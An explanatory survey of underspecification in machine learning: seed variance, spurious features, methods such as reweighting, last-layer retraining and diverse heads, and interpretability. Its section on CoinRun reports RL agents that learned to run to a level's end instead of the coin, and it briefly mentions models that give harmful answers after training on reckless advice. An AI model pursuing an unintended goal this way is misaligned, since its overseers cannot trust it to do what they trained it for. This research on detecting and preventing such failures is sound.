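Some of the variation in test accuracy between random seeds arises only because test sets are finite. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 copies of a small image network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best copy beat the worst by 1.4 points, but this gap does not by itself show that some seeds are better than others.

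Jordan tested whether some copies were really better by splitting the 10,000 test photographs in half. If they were, the copies that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The quarter of copies that scored highest on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second.

The explanation is that different copies make nearly independent errors. Let eᵢ be the share of copies that get test example i wrong, and n the number of examples. If errors on different examples are independent, then the variance of the test score due to chance is:

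chance variance = (1/n²) · Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)

Subtracting this from the observed variance gives an estimate of the variance due to real differences between copies, apart from a small correction for the size of the test set. On CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and chance accounted for 0.145. Subtracting the square of 0.145 from the square of 0.149 and taking the square root gives about 0.03 points. Any developer who has recorded which examples each copy got wrong can do the same calculation.

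For tasks with two labels, Jordan derives a shortcut that needs only the average error. It assumes a form of calibration: among the examples that a share q of the copies label positive, a share q really are positive. A random copy is then wrong about such an example with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance of its prediction is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaged over the test set, this gives:

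chance variance ≈ average error / (2n)

Suppose a subgroup has 400 examples and the average error is 20%. The standard deviation due to chance is √(0.2/800), or about 1.6 points, and the difference between two equally good copies has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. A gap of 3 points between two copies would be weak evidence of a real difference. This calculation assumes calibration, which may fail on shifted data, so the first formula is safer there.

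Jordan found that these results do not apply after a distribution shift, so they need not undermine D'Amour and colleagues' findings. He trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet. After removing the variation expected by chance, the standard deviation of accuracy across the copies was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary held-out photographs, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. Held-out accuracy explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on either shifted set.

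Both studies are consistent with underspecification, which predicts that copies of a model will perform almost equally on the training distribution and unequally elsewhere. Jordan's figures also show that the differences can be small, since a standard deviation of a quarter of a point would rarely matter in practice. The very wide spreads come from severe corruptions and from tests such as HANS that target one feature, and they matter to a developer to the extent that the model will receive such inputs.

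Jordan found one other exception when he fine-tuned the larger version of BERT 1,000 times on a small dataset. The real standard deviation was 2.08 points even without a shift, compared with 0.21 for the smaller version. The larger model's training was unstable, and some runs failed to learn the task well. In that situation the held-out score does identify better copies, so the copies must pass the second step of the procedure before a stress test can provide evidence of underspecification.

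### When held-out accuracy is a good guide

Another objection is that models with higher held-out accuracy usually do better on shifted data too. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which enlarging the model and the dataset together improved scores on many stress tests, closely in line with the gains on held-out data. In 2021, Miller and co-authors reported that out-of-distribution accuracy often tracks held-out accuracy. In the image results above, BiT likewise beat ResNet-50 by 10 points on the held-out photographs and by more on every stress test.

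This pattern appears across models whose held-out scores differ by many points, but it explains little about copies with nearly equal scores. From ResNet-50 to BiT, ObjectNet accuracy rose by about 2.5 points for each point of held-out accuracy. If the real held-out differences between copies of ResNet-50 are about 0.03 points, as they were for ResNet-18, this trend would explain a spread of less than 0.1 points on ObjectNet. The observed spread was 0.2 points on ObjectNet and 2.4 points on pixelated photographs. Most of the spread must then come from something that held-out accuracy does not measure.

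A developer can therefore reasonably use held-out accuracy to choose between two designs that are 10 points apart, but not between two copies of one design. Even between designs, the choice can be wrong if a spurious feature raises the held-out score, as happened with the surgical ink and the rescaled optimisation problems.

### What new seeds leave out

Changing the seed explores only part of the near-optimal set, so D'Amour and colleagues describe their procedure as conservative. One of their examples illustrates this limitation with a standard epidemic model, in which each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately.

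Suppose an epidemic initially grows at a rate of 0.2 per day. A transmission rate β of 0.3 per day with an infectious period D of 10 days fits the early data, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days. With the first pair, 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the epidemic, and with the second, less than 5%. The pair that gradient descent settles on depends on the starting value of D.

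If a developer draws the starting values of D from a narrow range, the forecasts will agree closely, although the data do not justify that agreement. D'Amour and colleagues confirmed that the distribution of starting values strongly affected the distribution of forecasts. Neural networks have the same problem. A new seed changes a network's starting weights, but the developer has already fixed the distribution they come from, along with the learning rate, batch size, optimiser and data format. Each of these choices may favour some features over others. In the genetic experiment on eye pressure, for example, a new seed would not have changed the choice of variants.

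Testing only different fine-tuning runs can also miss differences that come from pretraining. Among D'Amour and colleagues' 100 BERT models, those fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tended to have similar gender correlations, especially on the pronoun task. McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT, so they could not measure this variation, and neither can a developer who fine-tunes only one publicly available model.

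It seems to matter less which source of randomness the developer varies, at least for Jordan's image networks. Multiplying a single starting weight by 1.001 altered the trained network's predictions on 5.14% of the test photographs, and changing the entire seed altered them on 5.19%.

The number of copies also limits what the procedure can find. If scores follow a normal distribution, a standard deviation estimated from three copies has a 95% confidence interval of about half to six times the estimate. With 10 copies, the interval is 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Detecting rare failures can take even more copies. If each copy has a 10% chance of learning a harmful shortcut, there is a 73% chance that none of three copies will learn it, and a developer needs 29 copies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

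### How to list every good model

For some simple kinds of model, a computer can find every near-optimal model without sampling. Decision trees, which ask a series of questions about the features and end in a label, are one example. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that programs can now find all the accurate trees of limited size for a given dataset.

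The task is hard because the number of possible decision trees grows quickly with the number of features and levels. With 10 yes-or-no features and two levels of questions, there are 12,960 trees, given 10 choices for the first question, 9 for each of the two follow-up questions, and 16 ways to label the four endpoints. With 100 features and three levels, there are about 23 quadrillion. A search can avoid most of them by discarding any partly built tree whose finished branches already make too many errors, because nothing added later can undo those errors.

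A developer can learn things from the complete list of trees that retraining cannot reveal. In the original two-feature example, a tree that splits only on the core feature and a tree that splits only on the spurious feature both make no errors. The list contains both, so the developer learns of the tie without collecting any shifted data, but still has to decide which feature is the core one. In the version where the core feature matches the label on 90% of examples and the spurious feature on 95%, a tolerance of one point leaves only the tree that uses the spurious feature. If every tree on a list relies on a suspect feature, no model of that kind can match their held-out scores without it.

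Breiman, the statistician who named the Rashomon effect in 2001, used it to criticise his own field. Rudin recounts that Breiman imagined two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual tests but lead to different conclusions about how nature produced the data. Rudin is more hopeful about the effect, because when many models are equally accurate, some are probably simple enough for a person to read and see which features they use.

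Rudin's argument applies mainly to noisy problems, such as predicting whether someone will commit another crime. Noise makes it harder to tell good models from slightly worse ones, which enlarges the set of models that count as good. She expects a weaker effect in image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that equally good models are common there too, because a photograph contains many features that identify the same object. Nobody can list all the good networks for such a task, but one alternative is to train models to differ from one another, as "How to make training favour the intended feature" describes.

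### Language models that learn different rules

Researchers can control exactly which rules fit a small language model's training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A model can do this by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the main clause's auxiliary, which is the correct rule in English. The rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", but the training questions included no such sentence.

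Every model scored 100% on the held-out test. Their results on sentences where the rules give different answers depended on a second task, copying statements. When none of the copied statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" in the example, all 50 seeds failed to learn the correct rule. When all of them did, the models strongly favoured it. The copied statements contained no direct information about how to form questions, but they made the correct grammatical structure more useful to the model.

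When the training data mixed both kinds of statement, the results depended on the seed. Some runs settled at either 0% or 100% accuracy on the separating sentences, which means they applied one rule consistently. In other runs, accuracy on these sentences rose and fell throughout training while held-out accuracy stayed constant. For these unsettled runs, when the developer stops training affects the result as much as the seed does. Stress-testing several saved versions from the same run would reveal this without any extra training.

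Qin and colleagues also varied the number of different sentence structures in the copied statements. With fewer than five, the models memorised those structures and did not apply the rule to new ones. With five to 20, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, the models reliably learned the correct rule. The data were artificial, with a vocabulary of only 72 items, so these thresholds do not carry over to ordinary text.

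An average is misleading when results fall into two clusters. If eight copies of a model score 100% and two score 0%, the mean is 80%, which describes none of them. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such clusters in a larger model, Qwen2.5, whose smallest version has half a billion weights. Training it many times from scratch would have taken too much computation, so they made 80 copies, gave the last layers of each new random weights, and trained each copy further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions.

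When questions made up 10% of the training mixture, one cluster of copies scored 25% or more on a multiple-choice test, where guessing scores 25%. Another cluster scored near 0% because those copies had not learned to answer in the required format. The loss on the training text showed no such split. With 1.5 billion weights, the model scored at least about 25% with every seed on the same mixture, but it split in the same way when the mixture contained fewer questions. These failures reflect a missing skill rather than a choice between two features, but they show that training losses can be smoothly distributed even when the models fall into two very different groups.

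### Evidence from larger models

Evidence on seeds in larger models is limited, because few groups can afford to repeat the training, and it is mixed. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights on worked mathematics problems, using three seeds. Late in training, the score on a mathematics test had risen from 77.8% to 90.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 points. Scores on tests outside mathematics also changed similarly for all three seeds. On a test of truthfulness, for example, the score fell from 94.4% to 81.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. In this case, the seed mattered much less than the training data. But three seeds are too few to rule out rare exceptions, and none of these tests was designed to separate two features.

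*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises work that repeated language-model pretraining with new seeds, and describes the results as broadly stable apart from some outlier runs. By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that fine-tuning runs differed by about twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. It recommends repeating an unchanged training recipe with new seeds before comparing it with another. Any improvement smaller than the resulting spread may be due to chance.

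In subgroup tests, a model that is less accurate overall can look unfair to particular groups. This happened with the speech recogniser of Ginjala and colleagues, which also showed a large seed effect on a second collection of recordings. The measure of unequal performance between accents that varied most from seed to seed had a correlation of 0.94 with the overall word error rate. Once the researchers removed the effect of overall accuracy, only 4% of the measure's variation between seeds remained.

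When retraining is too expensive, a developer can still run stress tests on the one trained model. D'Amour and colleagues emphasise that the results apply only to that trained model, not to its design or training method. The developer must therefore test the exact version that people will use, and test again after any retraining. The section "How a model's internals can show which rule it learned" covers attempts to predict a trained model's behaviour from its internal structure.

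Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, show what stress tests can find without changing the random seed. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights on simple facts, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work. Each kind of fact always appeared in its own sentence pattern, defined by the order of parts of speech such as nouns and verbs, so the models could use the pattern as a shortcut. To test whether they did, the researchers asked for the same facts in a pattern that belonged to another kind of fact.

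| Model size | Usual pattern | Another fact's pattern | Usual pattern, opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| 7 billion | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 13 billion | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

The numbers are the share of prompts for which the model gave the original answer. Replacing key words with their opposites hardly changed the models' answers, but changing the pattern roughly halved accuracy. The largest model depended on the pattern at least as much as the smallest. Because all three sizes had the same weakness, the likely cause is the training data, and models retrained with new seeds would probably have the same weakness.

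The size of the drop may overstate the problem. Shaib and colleagues used neutral sentences that stated only that two things were related, to avoid giving away the kind of fact. In some cases the pattern may have been the only clue to which fact the sentence called for, so a model could reasonably have used it. The answers to prompts with the opposite meaning are stronger evidence of a shortcut, because the words in those prompts no longer supported the models' answers.

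## How to make training favour the intended feature

A developer who has found a shortcut can try to retrain the model to rely on the core feature. Repeating the same procedure on the same data seldom works, so successful methods add something the original training lacked. Some need a label for the spurious feature on every training example. Others need these labels on only a few hundred examples, use an assumption about how networks learn instead of labels, or rely on a person to choose between trained models.

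### Reweighting known groups

A developer who knows the spurious feature can divide the training data into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature. Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Only 240 of the 4,795 pictures show a bird on the wrong background for its label, so these pictures contribute little to the average error that ordinary training minimises.

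Reweighting multiplies the error on each example by a weight that is larger for rarer groups. To see how this changes which feature pays, take 1,000 examples from the version of the two-feature example in which the core feature matches the label 90% of the time and the spurious feature 95%. The spurious feature is wrong on 50 examples and the core feature on 100. Suppose that 5 of those 100 are among the 50 exceptions to the spurious correlation, and the other 95 are among the remaining 950 examples. If each exception has weight w and every other example has weight 1, the total errors are:

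model that uses the spurious feature: 50w

model that uses the core feature: 95 + 5w

Without reweighting (w = 1), the spurious feature has the lower total error, 50 against 100. The core feature has the lower total once w exceeds about 2.1. Developers commonly choose weights that give every group the same total weight, which here means w = 19. The errors then total 950 for the spurious feature and 190 for the core feature, out of 1,900. The spurious feature therefore has a weighted error of 50%, no better than guessing, while the core feature still has 10%.

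A related method, group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the average error within the group where that error is highest. In the example, this worst-group error is 100% for the spurious feature and 10% for the core feature. Training keeps shifting weight towards the group with the highest error at that point, so the developer does not have to fix the weights in advance. But the method needs a group label for every training example, and it can overfit small groups, as Nguyen (2022) notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*.

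### How large models defeat reweighting

Reweighting works in the example because each model has to make some errors. A large network can avoid errors on the training data by memorising examples, fitting each one through details that occur in no other example. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) showed that memorising can cancel the effect of the weights.

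A network that can memorise has at least two ways to fit all 1,000 examples. It can use the spurious feature and memorise the 50 exceptions, or use the core feature and memorise the 100 examples on which that feature is wrong. Either way every error is zero, so multiplying errors by 19 has no effect. The outcome depends on which exact fit the training method finds, and for a linear classifier this is the one with the smallest norm. In very high dimensions, the details of different examples are nearly at right angles to one another, so each memorised example adds about the same amount to the squared norm. Memorising 50 examples adds less than memorising 100, so the model uses the spurious feature.

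Sagawa and colleagues proved a version of this argument for linear classifiers. When a model can separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent approaches the same max-margin classifier whether or not the examples are weighted. If the spurious feature has little noise and at most one example in 2,001 breaks the correlation, a large enough model has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, while a small model that cannot memorise the training data can keep it below a quarter.

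Exceptions are usually more common than that, but the effect also appeared in experiments. On the celebrity photographs, where blond men are the rare group, the smallest reweighted network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. Networks large enough to fit all the training data had a lower average error, but their worst-group error was above 60%. In simulations where 10% of examples were exceptions, the worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and about 55% for very large ones. When the groups were made equal in size, large models did better than small ones on the worst group.

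One way to favour the core feature is to discard examples from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. In the 1,000-example case, the developer would keep the 50 exceptions and 50 of the others. A model that uses the spurious feature must still memorise 50 examples, but one that uses the core feature now needs to memorise only about 10. On the celebrity photographs, this procedure kept 3.4% of the training data. A large network trained on those examples had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%, compared with 25.6% and 11.3% for the small reweighted network.

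A strong penalty on large weights also lowers the worst-group error of a large reweighted network, but raises its average error somewhat. In ridge regression without reweighting, such a penalty increased reliance on the spurious feature. The results probably differ because the penalty stops the reweighted network from memorising the exceptions, so upweighting them continues to influence training.

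### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained an image network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched the bird. On test images with both matching and mismatched backgrounds, its worst-group accuracy was 38.4%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

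One method keeps the trained network and replaces only its last layer. The new layer is a logistic regression fitted to a small dataset in which all groups are the same size. Fitting it takes minutes, even for large networks. The method works better with held-out examples than with the original training examples, probably because the network has already fitted the training examples.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets. In CivilComments, a model must detect toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is a mention of a demographic group such as women or Muslims.

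| Task | Ordinary training | Group DRO | New last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| Celebrity hair colour | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

Both methods lowered average accuracy on every task. The average gives most weight to the common groups, where the shortcut works, so a developer who looks only at average accuracy would choose ordinary training.

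A new last layer can't use a feature that the network didn't learn or has discarded. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images that paired a handwritten digit with a car or truck, with the vehicle as the core feature. When the digit matched the label in 99% of training images, the new layer could recover the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone. When the digit matched in every image, recovery was much worse. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (2024) that networks sometimes lose important features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by fitting the new classifier to features from every layer.

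Retraining the last layer also has a limited effect on biases that are spread through the whole network. When shape and texture conflict, an ordinary ImageNet network classifies by shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues raised this to 34.0% by retraining the last layer on images without their normal textures, whereas training the entire network on such images gives 81.4%.

### Using a first model's errors in place of group labels

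Labelling the background of every training picture is expensive. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) does without these labels by assuming that networks learn spurious features first. It trains a network for a limited time and records which training examples that network gets wrong. It then trains a second network on data in which those examples are repeated many times.

If the first network in the 1,000-example case uses the spurious feature, its errors are the 50 exceptions, and repeating them has the same effect as reweighting. But if it uses the core feature, its errors are the 100 examples on which that feature is wrong. The spurious feature is right on 95 of them, so repeating them would push the second network towards the spurious feature.

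The assumption held fairly well on Waterbirds. The first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, which made up 19.1% of its errors but only 1.2% of the training data. The second network's worst-group accuracy was 86.7%, up from 72.6% with ordinary training. The assumption held less well on MultiNLI, where the worst group made up 2.2% of the errors and 1.0% of the data, and worst-group accuracy rose only from 67.9% to 72.6%. This fits Holstege and colleagues' suggestion that negation words are not a simple feature. Across four benchmarks, the method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO.

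Just Train Twice still depends on some group labels, because Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set to decide how long to train the first network and how many times to repeat the examples it misclassified. When they tuned these settings for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on the celebrity photographs. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled pictures were enough for tuning, but with half that number worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that developers who have such labels should train on them as well as use them for tuning.

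### Modelling the whole input

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, did without group labels even for tuning. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given the input. A generative classifier learns the probability of the whole input given each label, then applies Bayes' rule:

p(label | input) ∝ p(input | label) · p(label)

A generative classifier labels a photograph by estimating how probable that exact photograph would be if it showed a waterbird and if it showed a landbird, then comparing the two. An ordinary classifier has little left to learn once it can use the background to classify photographs correctly and confidently, but a generative classifier must still learn the bird's shape to model the pixels. In experiments with the CivilComments dataset, the training signal from common examples soon vanished for an ordinary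 classifier but stayed steady for a generative one.

The table gives accuracy in per cent after the change in conditions. The scores cannot be compared with those in the previous table, because Li and colleagues trained every model from scratch and tuned it on ordinary held-out data.

| Test | Ordinary | Just Train Twice | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
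| Celebrity hair colour, worst group | 50.5 | 42.1 | 69.4 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 53.3 | 55.6 | 61.4 |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | 78.3 | 65.8 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images, worst region in a new period | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |

The generative classifier's advantage is not always this large. On the celebrity photographs, an ordinary classifier trained on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people reached 68.9%, almost the same as the generative model. On CivilComments, the generative classifier's ordinary held-out accuracy was 79.8%, about 11 points lower than with standard training. The image models also differed greatly in size, although enlarging the ordinary ones did not help.

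The method assumes that the core feature varies less than the spurious one among examples with the same label. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a simple generative classifier that models each class as a normal distribution. Their core feature equals the label plus noise with standard deviation σ. Their spurious feature has a fixed magnitude B and matches the label's sign in 90% of examples. The classifier weights each feature in proportion to the difference between its class means divided by its variance within a class. With σ = 0.15 and unlimited data, the core feature therefore contributes on average 20 times as much to the output as the spurious one. B cancels out of this ratio, so amplifying the spurious feature does not increase its relative contribution.

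With σ = 0.6, the core feature contributes only 1.25 times as much as the spurious feature. The classifier is wrong on about 37% of the inputs where the spurious feature has the wrong sign, even though the core feature alone would predict 95% of labels correctly. In Li and colleagues' simulations, the generative classifier did worse than logistic regression at this noise level, both before and after the shift.

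The amount of computation is another obstacle, because the model must evaluate the input once for every possible label, and the image models need many evaluations for each one. Li and colleagues call the computation needed to use them "impractically high".

### Giving the model the unwanted trait during training

Developers of language models sometimes have examples of the behaviour they want to avoid. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used such examples when the training data showed a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one case, the data were French answers that recklessly recommended extreme sports. The researchers wanted the model to learn only to answer in French, but training on reckless advice can also make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

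An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The method has three steps:

1. Train an adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. Attach this adapter, freeze it, and train a new task adapter on the mixed data.
3. Remove the frozen adapter and keep the task adapter.

The method in effect uses gradient starvation on purpose. During the second step, the model already shows the unwanted trait, so that part of the data causes little error and produces only a small gradient for training the task adapter to learn the trait.

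Riché and colleagues compared their method with inoculation prompting, in which a developer instructs the model to show the unwanted trait during training and later drops the instruction. In the French case, the adapters suppressed the harmful answers more than prompting did and preserved a similar amount of French. Across nine such tests, the basic adapter strongly suppressed unwanted traits but preserved less of the wanted ones than prompting did. Variants that adjust the strength of the frozen adapter preserved more. The confidence intervals are too wide to show how large the overall improvement is.

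Adapters have a clearer advantage over prompting when a prompt cannot produce the unwanted trait. One dataset contained French text in a cipher that the model could not write on request. With prompting, the model still learned both French and the cipher, whereas with adapters it learned some French but did not reliably learn the cipher.

The developer must know the unwanted trait and be able to demonstrate it separately. The method also works better for two traits that can appear together than for two features that compete to predict one label. In the tied two-feature example, an adapter that had learned the spurious feature would already predict every label, so the task adapter would have little error from which to learn the core feature.

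### Training several models that must differ

When the training data contain no exceptions, a developer can still train models that use different features, then choose between them. Teney and colleagues did this by penalising similarity between the models' input gradients. A model's input gradient lists how much its output changes when each input value changes. In the two-feature model, it is the pair of weights (a, b). The penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between two models' input gradients, so it is zero when the gradients are at right angles.

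The models (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit the tied data and, as a pair, incur no penalty. The same is true of the pair (1.2, −0.2) and (1/7, 6/7), so the penalty makes the models differ but does not force each one to use a single feature. With photographs, two models can avoid the penalty by responding to different isolated pixels and still make the same prediction for every real picture. Teney and colleagues therefore added a second penalty that keeps the gradients close to the ways real images vary, as estimated from unlabelled images.

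They tested the method on collages of four small pictures, each of which predicted the label perfectly in training. An ordinary network used only the handwritten digit. It scored 99.8% on a test where the digit was informative and about 50% on the tests where only one of the other pictures was informative. With both penalties and some further training, the best of eight models on each of the four tests averaged 84.8%, compared with 85.5% for networks trained directly for each test. Without the second penalty, even 128 models did not do as well.

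Reaching these averages requires picking the right model for each test. Teney and colleagues conclude that held-out performance cannot guide this choice without further assumptions. On images of tumours, held-out accuracy did not correlate with accuracy at a new hospital. But accuracy on a labelled 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, gave almost exactly the same ranking of the models as accuracy on the rest.

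Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, reduced the number of labels needed for this choice. They gave one network several output layers, called heads, and trained each to predict the training labels. They also trained the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled inputs from the setting where people would use the model. If the core and spurious features are unrelated in that setting, a head that uses one will be independent of a head that uses the other. Training the heads only to disagree would not be enough, because one head could reverse every answer of another while using the same feature.

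The developer then labels the inputs on which the heads disagree most and keeps the most accurate head. For the cow and camel classifier, one labelled photograph of a cow in a desert could be enough. Lee and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds after removing every training picture in which the background didn't match the bird. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 36.0% for choosing between two separately trained networks in the same way. With four labels, the method did better than last-layer retraining with 128.

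The method did worse on the original celebrity photographs, reaching 55.0%. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% there with group labels for tuning, but only 40.6% without them. The number of heads also matters. Teney and colleagues point out that training only two models cannot cover the four features in their collages.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

The same ambiguity arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the end earned the same reward as going to the coin. When the researchers moved the coin,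 the agent usually went past it to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different goal.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, training the agent on 100,000 levels and testing it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. The agent missed the coin in 40.9% of the test levels. A program that only moved and jumped to the right missed it in 44.5%, so the agent collected most of its coins only because they lay in its path.

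Several rules could explain this behaviour, such as going right or going to the wall. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. A separate part of the system, trained to predict future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, and its predictions barely changed when a coin was visible. So the two parts had learned different shortcuts from the same rewards.

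Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents skip it much less often, and more variation helped further. This is striking because an agent that missed about 45% of the moved coins, with only 2% of levels having one, would lose less than 1% of the possible reward.

Some tasks need a larger share of exceptions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was usually in one corner. With ordinary training, the mouse went to the corner regardless of where the cheese was, until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training levels. In a similar game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, exceptions in 1% of levels were enough.

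Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the agent's regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. Suppose the best score is 1 on every level and 1% of levels have the cheese away from the corner. An agent that scores 0 on those levels and 1 on the rest averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may produce it. But its regret on each of the rare levels is 1, the highest possible. Minimax-regret training minimises the agent's highest regret on any level. The researchers proved that an agent within ε of this minimum also scores within ε of the best possible average on any later mixture of the same levels, provided it can observe the whole level.

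In practice, a second program searches for levels on which the agent has high regret, and training concentrates on those. In the corner maze, every version tested learned to seek the cheese when it was outside the corner in 1% of levels. The most effective version, which was given the exact best score for each level, largely avoided the failure in all three games even when such levels made up 1 in 100,000.

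The best possible score on a level is usually unknown, so the program must estimate it from the agent's highest score so far on that level. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, high scores were rare on the levels that mattered, and one version using this estimate did worse than ordinary training. The search also fails if it cannot reach any level where the two goals differ, and the method depends on the reward being correct on those levels.

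Armstrong and colleagues studied an agent that receives no reward information from levels with a moved coin. They used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, a company that employs some of them. The agent first explored 50 such levels. ACE compared these recordings with the training levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then choose the intended one by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent missed the coin in 28.3% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, which requires no human choice, missed it in 34.6%.

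The paper's subtitle is "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", but the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Some of those misses may be due to a lack of skill rather than the wrong goal. A comparison with an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels would help distinguish these causes, but the paper does not include one. Because ACE is proprietary, other researchers can't easily check how much the result depends on this game.

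### When the features never disagree in labelled data

If the core and spurious features agree on every labelled example, there are no exceptions to upweight. The first model in Just Train Twice may make no errors, and the developer has no balanced dataset for training a new last layer. Lee and colleagues confirmed the problem by removing all the exceptions from three benchmarks. Ordinary training, group DRO and Just Train Twice all did poorly, and on some tasks their worst-group accuracy was below random guessing.

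A better training method could not make models favour the core feature in general. In the tied two-feature example, swapping the two features leaves every labelled example unchanged, so a method that treats all inputs alike is no more likely to favour the core feature than the other one. Real networks favour the feature that is easier to learn, which may not be the core one.

The developer has to supply knowledge about the task. They can create the missing examples, for instance by pasting images of cows onto sand backgrounds, but they must already suspect that the model relies on the background. Training several models to make different predictions on unlabelled data can reveal an ambiguity nobody suspected, if the data include inputs for which the intended and spurious features predict different labels.

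A person may then be able to choose a model without labelling anything new. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the training images again paired a digit with a vehicle, and the two always matched. Two heads gave the same answer to a training image, but heat maps of the regions that influenced them showed that one used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the label referred to the vehicle could pick the right head from that single image. This would be harder if both features occupied the same part of the image, as a digit's colour and shape do, because a heat map shows which region a model uses but not which property of that region.

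## How a model's internals can show which rule it learned

In Lee and colleagues' digit-and-vehicle experiment, heat maps let a person choose between two classifiers that gave identical answers. Researchers in the field of interpretability hope to do the same for models whose features are harder to see, by examining the weights and activity inside a trained network.

### Why equal scores are a reason to look inside

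A held-out test cannot distinguish between near-optimal models, and a stress test can do so only for a feature that the developer already suspects and can vary. But a trained model's weights determine how it will answer any unfamiliar input. A developer who could read those weights might learn which feature the model uses without suspecting it in advance or collecting new data.

This works in the two-feature example, where comparing the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6) shows that the second model relies more on the spurious feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, describes the hope that interpretability can become a "test set for safety" for much larger models, which developers could use to check whether a model that appears safe in training will also be safe in use.

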